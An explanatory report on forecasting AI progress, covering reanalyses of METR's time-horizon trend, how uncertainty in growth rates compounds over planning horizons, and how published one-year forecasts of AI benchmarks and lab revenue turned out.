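METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor, whether the time grows from 2 minutes to 4 or from 4 hours to 8. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption by replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve. They estimated the curve's shape from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

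The curve was close to straight at most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same vertical distance on METR's chart. The flexible version also better predicted results on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fitting. It changed the estimates most for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals.

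The break in the trend is unlikely to be an effect of the scale, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o had time horizons of a few minutes, so models were crossing the easy stretch at about the time the trend steepened. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the points almost coincided with those from METR's method. METR's chart therefore seems to follow the models' general ability on these tasks quite well, even where it misstates the length of task they can do. The ECI, which doesn't use human times, shows a break too. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

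They doubt that the same relationship must continue. When they wrote, in October 2026, METR's longest tasks took about 30 hours. Difficulty might rise unusually slowly or steeply among longer tasks, and only results from those tasks could show which. For example, if difficulty rose slowly between week-long and month-long tasks, a modest improvement in the models could quickly take time horizons through that range.

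ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shows why errors in the human times affect the growth rate much less than they affect the time horizons. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as they should be, every task's human time would be twice as long as it should be, and so would every model's time horizon. On a logarithmic chart, the trend line would move up by one doubling but keep its slope. In the reanalysis, accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

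An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler points out that such an error could arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, though he could not test this without more data from METR. If so, their times would be shorter than the people on the easier tasks would have needed. The recent models, which face the longest tasks, would then have true time horizons above the published ones, and growth would have been faster than METR estimated.

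The time horizons of the newest models are much less certain than the slope of the trend. In January 2026, the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes, down from 4.4 times the estimate on the original tasks. By March, the uncertainty had grown again. Cotra reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is 11 to 16 months of progress at the revised doubling times of 89 and 131 days.

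Saturation explains most of this. Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that it fails about half the time, and few of METR's tasks were still that hard. The lengths of many hard tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Running the models more often would hardly have helped, because in 83% of cases a model either succeeded or failed every time it repeated a task, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

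Finally, much of the public evidence has a single origin. Of the 71 quantitative results in the August audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. By the audit's calculation, which also accounts for how unevenly the rest were spread, the collection was less diverse than one drawn equally from two sources. METR's points on the chart share tasks, staff and statistical choices, so a single error could affect all of them. This makes the agreement with the ECI valuable, since Epoch AI collects different data and analyses them differently. But the two are not fully independent, because both draw heavily on programming and test the same few companies' models.

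Only seven of the 62 models in the audit had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the compute used to train them. None of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a time horizon, and most developers of closed models had not disclosed how much compute they used. This makes it hard to test from public records whether steady growth in compute spending caused the steady growth in capability. Anyone who extrapolates the trend is relying on its past regularity without knowing what caused it.

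### Signs of another speed-up

A further trend break may have begun in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company's internal information. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), its main finding is that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the previous 12 months, measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR thinks the faster pace has lasted mainly because AI is automating AI research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

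The estimate is rough. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and describes a different comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders cannot easily check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

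Epoch AI's public scores offer a partial check on METR's estimate. Anthropic's best models gained 13.5 points a year from the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 18 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July. By these figures, Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by between a third and two-thirds, which is in the lower part of METR's interval.

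The frontier as a whole kept rising at 14 points a year over those months, because OpenAI or Google DeepMind held the record until June 2026 while Anthropic was gaining on them. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may just be catching up, which tends to be easier than leading. If the acceleration is more than that, the frontier should have begun to rise faster once Anthropic was setting the record, and a forecast that assumes 14 points a year would now be too low.

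## Why errors grow with distance and the middle is hardest

A forecaster who assumes too low a growth rate will hardly notice the mistake after six weeks, but after three years the forecast may be useless. Many business decisions, however, depend on a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can do a certain job by a certain date. Such questions can be hardest to answer when the date is neither very near nor very far away.

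### How doubt about the growth rate compounds

Suppose two forecasters agree on how capable AI is today but disagree about its doubling time. One thinks it is d₁ months and the other thinks it is d₂, which is shorter. After t months, the first expects growth by a factor of 2^(t/d₁) and the second by 2^(t/d₂). Their forecasts then differ by the factor

2^(t × (1/d₂ − 1/d₁)).

METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months. Its estimate from the original tasks for models released since 2024 was 109 days, or 3.6 months. With these two values, the bracket is about 0.135, so the gap between the forecasts doubles every 7.4 months. The figures in the table come from this arithmetic, and nobody has published them as a forecast.

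| Distance | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Gap between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.15× | 1.30× | 1.14× |
| 3 months | 1.35× | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× | 3.1× |
| 18 months | 5.9× | 32× | 5.4× |
| 3 years | 35× | 1,024× | 29× |

Over VandeHei's six weeks, choosing the wrong rate puts a forecast off by 14%, far less than the uncertainty in any new model's measured time horizon. Over three years, it puts the forecast off by a factor of 29. Even a forecaster who assumed a doubling time of 4 months when it was actually 3.6 would be too low by a factor of two after three years.

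Using the newest growth rate doesn't remove the uncertainty, because that rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January revision, described a speed-up from 3.3-fold to tenfold growth a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

A three-year forecast by Ho and colleagues shows this compounding. In late 2025 they estimated that frontier models were gaining 0.55 of their capability units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. By their conversion, time horizons grow about 5-fold a year at the low end of that interval and 12-fold at the high end. The two ends differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year and a little over 11 after three. For October 2028 they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the top is also a little over 11 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore seems to explain nearly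 all of the interval's width. The interval doesn't include the possibility that the rate itself changes, which they discuss separately.

### Turning levels into dates

A company usually wants to know when something will happen. If a job needs a time horizon M times as long as today's, the wait is

d × log₂ M months.

A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 23 months at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. (These dates assume that every doubling is equally hard for the models, which Nguyen and Fithian showed is not quite true.)

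The same formula converts an error in today's measurements into an error in the forecast date. If every published time horizon were ten times too long, a forecaster who knew the growth rate would expect each new ability 23 or 12 months too early, depending on that rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defends its forecasts on this basis, noting that a tenfold error would change arrival times by only about two years.

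A higher standard of reliability also delays every forecast date by a fixed amount. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2, compared two meanings of "80% success". One is succeeding 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length. The other is succeeding on 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length, which is harder because the difficult ones lower the average. Under steady exponential growth, moving from the first meaning to the second delayed the forecast dates by 20 months, both for month-long tasks and for tasks that would take a person 125 years. A statistician who does some work with METR commented that his own model gave much longer time horizons under the stricter meaning, so the true delay may be shorter.

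An error in the estimated growth rate shifts forecasts of distant milestones more than forecasts of near ones. The two doubling times give dates 11 months apart for a tenfold rise and 23 months apart for a hundredfold rise.

### Why the middle can be hardest

Suppose an AI agent would need a time horizon ten times as long as today's to do the support specialist's job at the invoice start-up. In a three-month plan, the founders can assume that agents won't be able to do the job, since even the faster rate gives growth of only 1.8 times, and in a three-year plan they can assume that agents will, since even the slower rate gives 35 times. They can't safely assume either at 18 months, when the slower rate gives 5.9 times and the faster one gives 32.

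Let p be the chance that AI can do the job by the date in the plan. The founders' best guess is whichever answer is likelier, so their chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. For early dates p is close to zero, and for much later dates it is close to one. In between, p passes through one half, where their best guess is no better than a coin toss. If every arrival date between months 12 and 23 were equally likely, p would be a little over one half at month 18.

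The gap between the two forecasts keeps growing after that. By month 36 they differ by a factor of 29, but both are well above what the job needs, so the disagreement no longer affects the answer.

When this difficult period comes depends on how far away the threshold is. If the job needed only twice today's time horizon, the period would run from roughly month 4 to month 7. If it needed a hundred times as much, the period would run from about month 24 to month 47. The whole period falls between six months and three years when the threshold is about 3 to 35 times today's level. The medium term is therefore hardest for jobs that AI can't do yet but is not very far from doing. A company with many such questions, each with its own threshold, will have some that become difficult much earlier or much later than that.

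The reanalysis of METR's data extended three growth curves to estimate when models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time. Together, the curves' 95% ranges for that date ran from March 2027 to May 2029. Anyone who trusted the curves could have predicted that models would not reach this level in 2026 and would reach it by 2030, but would have had to guess about early 2028. Newer models will have moved these dates.

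### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if the trend continues at least until AI crosses the threshold. The same reanalysis included a fourth curve, in which ability levels off at a ceiling. This curve fit the past data about as well as the others but almost never reached month-long tasks.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also fitted an S-shaped curve, mainly to estimate its inflection point, where growth begins to slow. Because the dataset was small, they fitted the curve to all of it and held back no later results to test it. METR rejects this kind of curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but a ceiling could still exist.

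A possible ceiling on progress matters most for distant dates. If the founders think there is a 20% chance that progress stops short of the threshold, p can never rise above 80%, and the three-year plan has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. That plan is still easier to make than the 18-month one. But if they put the chance of a ceiling at 50%, p approaches 50% at distant dates and never passes it, so the middle is no longer the hardest period to plan for.

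The argument also holds only if the decision depends on crossing a threshold. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) describe one that matters to any software company, the point at which a customer would rather build a tool than buy it. In their framework, this happens when the cost of writing, checking and maintaining the tool, plus the expected cost of its failures, falls below the full cost of buying. The framework also allows an adjustment for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. Better AI may make writing the tool cheaper, but they treat its effect on checking, maintenance and failures as an open question. They therefore call their projections from METR's trend an extrapolation, not a forecast of customers switching.

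Each customer decides whether to build or buy software based on its own staff, data and needs, so the seller has to forecast how many will leave. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had already skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. If the invoice start-up has 200 customers, some may leave next month and others never. Its founders could be sure that the first customers will have left by year three and still not know how much revenue will remain.

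The long term is usually hardest when the exact level matters. Someone sizing a data centre for three years from now would need 35 times today's capacity if demand for compute grew at the slower rate in the table, or 1,024 times if it grew at the faster one. There is no threshold above which this difference stops mattering.

Falling costs are an exception. At Epoch AI's slowest and fastest rates of price decline, 9-fold and 900-fold a year, a $900 job would cost $520 or $164 in three months, and $11 or a tenth of a cent in two years. The ratio between the forecasts keeps growing, but the difference in dollars is largest at about three months and then shrinks. A company with a fixed amount of work would therefore find its bill hardest to predict in the short term. (A company that uses more AI as it gets cheaper gets no such relief.)

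### Random shocks and short records

The calculations so far assume smooth growth at an unknown rate. Real technologies also have good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond represented them with a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, and the drift, μ, is the average yearly change in that logarithm. The shock, nₜ, is random, with mean zero and variance K², so K measures how much a typical year departs from the average. Each shock permanently changes the level from which the next year starts. In contrast, fitting a straight line through all the points, as METR does with its time horizons, treats departures from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short distances.

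To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value and added τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. There are τ of them, and the variances of independent shocks add up. The second term comes from not knowing the true drift, which is estimated by the average of m past changes. That average has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the average by τ to make the forecast multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.

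The two terms are equal when τ = m. For shorter forecasts, future shocks contribute more to the error, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the distance. For longer ones, the badly estimated drift contributes more, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the distance.

Most of Farmer and Lafond's backtests on 53 technologies used m = 5, so each forecast relied on only six years of data. Squared errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, out to 20 years, but were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to the model and chose its strength to match the errors. A match at one distance would therefore be weak evidence for the model, but a single value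 fit the errors across the whole range.

Several of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied went through trend breaks, and the forecast errors include the effects of those breaks. They still concluded that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Errors also fell as m, the length of the record used, rose from 4 to 16.

AI has progressed at its current pace only since September 2024, or about nine quarters. If each quarter counts as one step, m is 9, and uncertainty about the drift accounts for τ/(m + τ) of the expected squared error in a forecast τ quarters ahead. That share is 10% at one quarter, 40% at 18 months and 57% at three years. Using the 31 quarters since early 2019 instead would lower the shares to 3%, 16% and 28%.

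More frequent model releases wouldn't solve this. Average growth over a period depends only on the first and last values, so dividing the same nine quarters into 27 months leaves the estimated growth rate just as uncertain. More frequent data can reduce measurement error, but only a longer record can show whether growth in those two years was unusually fast by chance. Forecasters can get a longer record today only by including the years before 2024, when capability grew about half as fast.

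AI has improved more steadily than other technologies would suggest. Across Farmer and Lafond's data, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a typical yearly shock put a fast-improving technology about three-quarters of a year's progress ahead or behind. None of the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data strayed from the trend by more than about eight weeks' progress. But Epoch AI fitted that trend afterwards to less than two years of scores, and a random walk can look quite straight for that long.

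Checking a forecast with a second method of extrapolation may be less reassuring than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend a cost trend over time with forecasts that link cost to total units produced. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Which curve to extend

Even after settling on a growth rate, a forecaster has to decide whether it will stay constant. Epoch AI tested eight answers in an April 2026 backtest. In the formulas below, y is a capability score, t is time, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

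| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt |
| Two lines, for reasoning models and the rest | y = a + bt, fitted separately to each group |
| Line with a possible bend | y = a + bt, with one change of slope if the data support it |
| Line with slow acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) |
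| Hyperbola, which reaches infinity at t₀ | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

For METR's measure, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line already means exponential growth. The "exponential" curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI used an expanding training window. For the ECI, it began with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve to only those and compared the predictions with all later scores. It then repeated this, adding one model to the training data each time. At each step it measured the error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test because a longer period would have left too few results to check.

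The two separate lines ranked first on most measures. To test each ranking, Epoch AI removed individual models, or blocks of 10% of the data, and checked whether the top-ranked curve changed. It still counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. Enough curves met this threshold that Epoch AI gave no precise growth rate.

The backtest is a weaker guide for medium-term plans. Its longest test covers 12 months but averages in the nearer months, so it understates the error at a full year. The curves are also fitted without the later scores, but the people who chose the curves could see those scores. For example, Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models needed a separate line, while a forecaster in June 2024 had no such models to fit.

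Curves that differ little over six months can differ widely later. In the reanalysis of METR's data, steady exponential growth put the average date for month-long tasks at September 2028, and the quadratic curve put it ten months earlier. For 125-year tasks, the gap grew to 31 months, with the exponential curve giving July 2032 and the quadratic curve December 2029.

New data will gradually show which curve is right, though perhaps not soon enough for someone who has to decide this quarter. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that, with moderate noise, their method could detect it within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change in speed. On the real scores, it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. They had set the alarm to go off at a doubling, so it would have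 missed this change, which was the largest in the record.

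## How one-year forecasts of AI have turned out

Forecasts published in advance are a stricter test than a backtest, and several sets for the end of 2025 or 2026 are now old enough to check.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most detailed set of forecasts comes from AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it asked people to forecast benchmark scores, revenue and other measures for the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest promoted the survey on X, through its mailing list and among its contacts, so it attracted volunteers with a strong interest in AI. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more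 cheaply than human workers by 2030.

The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column is the share of those ranges that did contain it.

| Question | Figure when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
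| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
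| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

RE-Bench scores can exceed 1 because 1 stands for a strong human solution, which a model can improve on.

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate partly because of luck. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 that raised the record from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. These errors offset each other in the combined forecast of 40%. A company that consulted these forecasters in early December would have planned for AI that could solve about one problem in ten. If it had consulted them a month later, it would have planned for AI that could solve half.

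Respondents' forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high. They reasoned that developers were training models specifically for the benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and could not fully explain why scores fell short. All the models it had ever run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so reaching 88% required a single model to solve more problems than all of them combined.

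The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected developers to withhold high scores because such scores might suggest that a model was dangerous. AI Digest also told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents forecast a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved their error.

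### Why revenue was harder to forecast

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the Cybench forecast was too low by 20 percentage points. The revenue error seems much worse partly because Cybench scores are percentages, which cannot rise above 100, so errors near the top look small. METR and Epoch AI both model success in terms of odds. On that scale, the forecasters thought a Cybench success would be 1.6 times as likely as a failure, but it was 4.6 times as likely, an error of a factor of 2.8. The forecasts for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were each out by a factor of about 1.75, in opposite directions. Judged by the forecasters' own ranges, revenue was still the biggest surprise, since only 57.7% of those ranges contained the outcome.

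An outdated baseline explains about half of the error. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, but this total included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion baseline, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was nearly 4.8-fold.

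Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had misread the question and forecast revenue for the whole of 2025 instead of annualised revenue. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. Cotra, who came third in the survey, admits on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she misread it. Her forecast of $17 billion was close to the three companies' total revenue for the year, but she had reached it by multiplying the baseline AI Digest supplied, so she would probably have given the same number even if she had read the question correctly.

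Combining the companies' revenue may have hidden some of the growth. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster without either company needing to speed up.

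A forecaster could have allowed for this by extending each company's growth separately. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.6 billion to about $5.5 billion during 2024, and another year at that rate would have brought it to $19 billion. Anthropic had about $0.9 billion, and another tenfold rise would have brought it to $9 billion. Together these make $28 billion, within a tenth of the actual total. In January 2025, though, it would have been bold to assume that a company would grow tenfold again. The invoice start-up could make the same mistake if it forecast only its total sales while sales to one small group of customers were growing much faster than the rest.

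Epoch AI suggests a more general reason is that forecasters had worse data on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks. Worse data would lead to both overestimates and underestimates, and the forecasts included both. Respondents expected public concern about technology to reach more than three times its actual level, and some thought job losses would make AI a leading political worry within the year.

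AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it publishes for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. But in April 2025 the company replaced the rating system and dropped one of the four categories, persuasion, so nobody can score the persuasion forecast. A business that ties a contract or a budget to someone else's measure also risks having that measure changed or dropped.

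### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest task time horizon at the end of 2026. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. Seven weeks later she withdrew the forecast, saying it was much too conservative.

METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 prompted Cotra to reconsider her forecast, though the estimate alone was weak evidence. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the previous best model's 4 hours and 49 minutes, to 66 hours, already far beyond her forecast for December. Cotra did not take the exact number literally and also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, agents working from very precise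 instructions had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours. Her January forecast had implied a doubling time of about five months. At that pace, the 12-hour time horizon in February would grow to roughly 48 hours by December, so she must also have raised her estimate of the growth rate. Reaching 100 hours in the time left would require a doubling about every three and a half months.

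She also suspected that METR would struggle to measure time horizons that long. METR may get an answer from the longer tasks it has since added, but that answer will come from a different set of tasks than the one she started with.

Cotra's other January forecasts have held up better. She expected the ECI record to be 169 at the end of 2026. It was 162.5 in June, and rising at 14 points a year, it would be between 169 and 170 at year's end. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten more of her forecasts as of mid-August. For each of five kinds of work, she had named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by December, and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

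By August AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also done a third, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not a readable paper. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her odds implied four easy successes and one hard one by December, so the August tally was not far from what one would expect.

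### Todd's scoring and the expert panel

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

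Todd also scored himself. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more bullish than most people on the forecasting panel he had joined. Yet his forecast for December 2026 was lower than the one AI Digest's respondents had made for December 2025, at least seven months before his. An executive would therefore have heard very different forecasts depending on which group they asked.

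Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was also much too low. He expected models to score 23% by the end of 2026, but they had scored 53% a year earlier. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. He now thinks it did so in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, although on a logarithmic scale it equals a rise from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

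Revenue again beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra's January median, which included xAI, was $110 billion, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Todd's median for leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

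The panel Todd joined belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast the longest task time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

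The experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. If they had used the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January for models since 2023, they would have forecast nearly six hours, as Todd did. In October, Todd thought his forecast was on track. The experts' forecast matches an extension of the older trend, though they may have had other reasons for caution.

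Scoring forecasts before they are due tends to make forecasters look too pessimistic. A model could pass a score forecast for December by October, proving the forecast too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. This problem affects Todd's review, Cotra's August tally and the comparison with the panel's medians. It hardly matters for FrontierMath, where the gap is very large, but it matters for milestones that AI was just about to reach.

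Forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores in earlier years. In 2021, forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what later happened on four AI measures, and experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general doubt about new technology doesn't explain their low AI forecasts. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

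### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and becoming superhuman within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the progress it describes for one year would take more than 18 months. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

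The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion, but Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

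Executives' forecasts have been further off. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website from AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and found one correct. The misses included forecasts that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that agents would join the workforce. The site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample. Its grades are harsher than Todd's partly because he counts a prediction as correct if it comes true up to a year late. A delay of that length still matters to a company that has hired or signed contracts based on the original date.

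The longest record comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That success rate is better than it sounds, because most of the predictions were of specific events that seldom happen, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for each verdict.

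Many of the wrong predictions were too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In other cases they foresaw a trend but named the wrong company. The invoice start-up faces the same difficulties when it tries to guess which model developer will add a delivery-note reader, and in which quarter. With half credit for partly correct answers, the authors scored 75% on what the AI industry would do and 63% on research, against 44% on hardware and 38% on investment. There were only four investment predictions, so the 38% could easily be due to chance.

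### Too low, or too sure

A forecaster can be wrong on average and still be honest about the uncertainty. Suppose two people forecast $16 billion for the AI companies' revenue in 2025, one with a range of $14–18 billion and the other with a range of $8–40 billion. Both are biased, because their central guess is too low, but only the first is overconfident. The bias would lead a data-centre supplier to build too little, but a supplier given the wider range would at least have considered what to do if it needed twice as much.

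Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% ranges given by AI Digest's respondents contained the outcome, so they were not overconfident about benchmarks. On revenue, many forecast too low and were too confident. However, fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The hundreds of ranges also amount to only seven separate tests, because all the ranges for a question are judged against the same outcome.

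In a forecasting exercise run by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, people's 90% intervals were too narrow. Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges and that the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. That looks more like bias than overconfidence, though five forecasts are too few to tell. If Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours is right, the outcome will fall in a range to which she gave a 20% chance in January, which should happen to a well-calibrated forecaster one time in five.

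### Whether the same people stayed accurate

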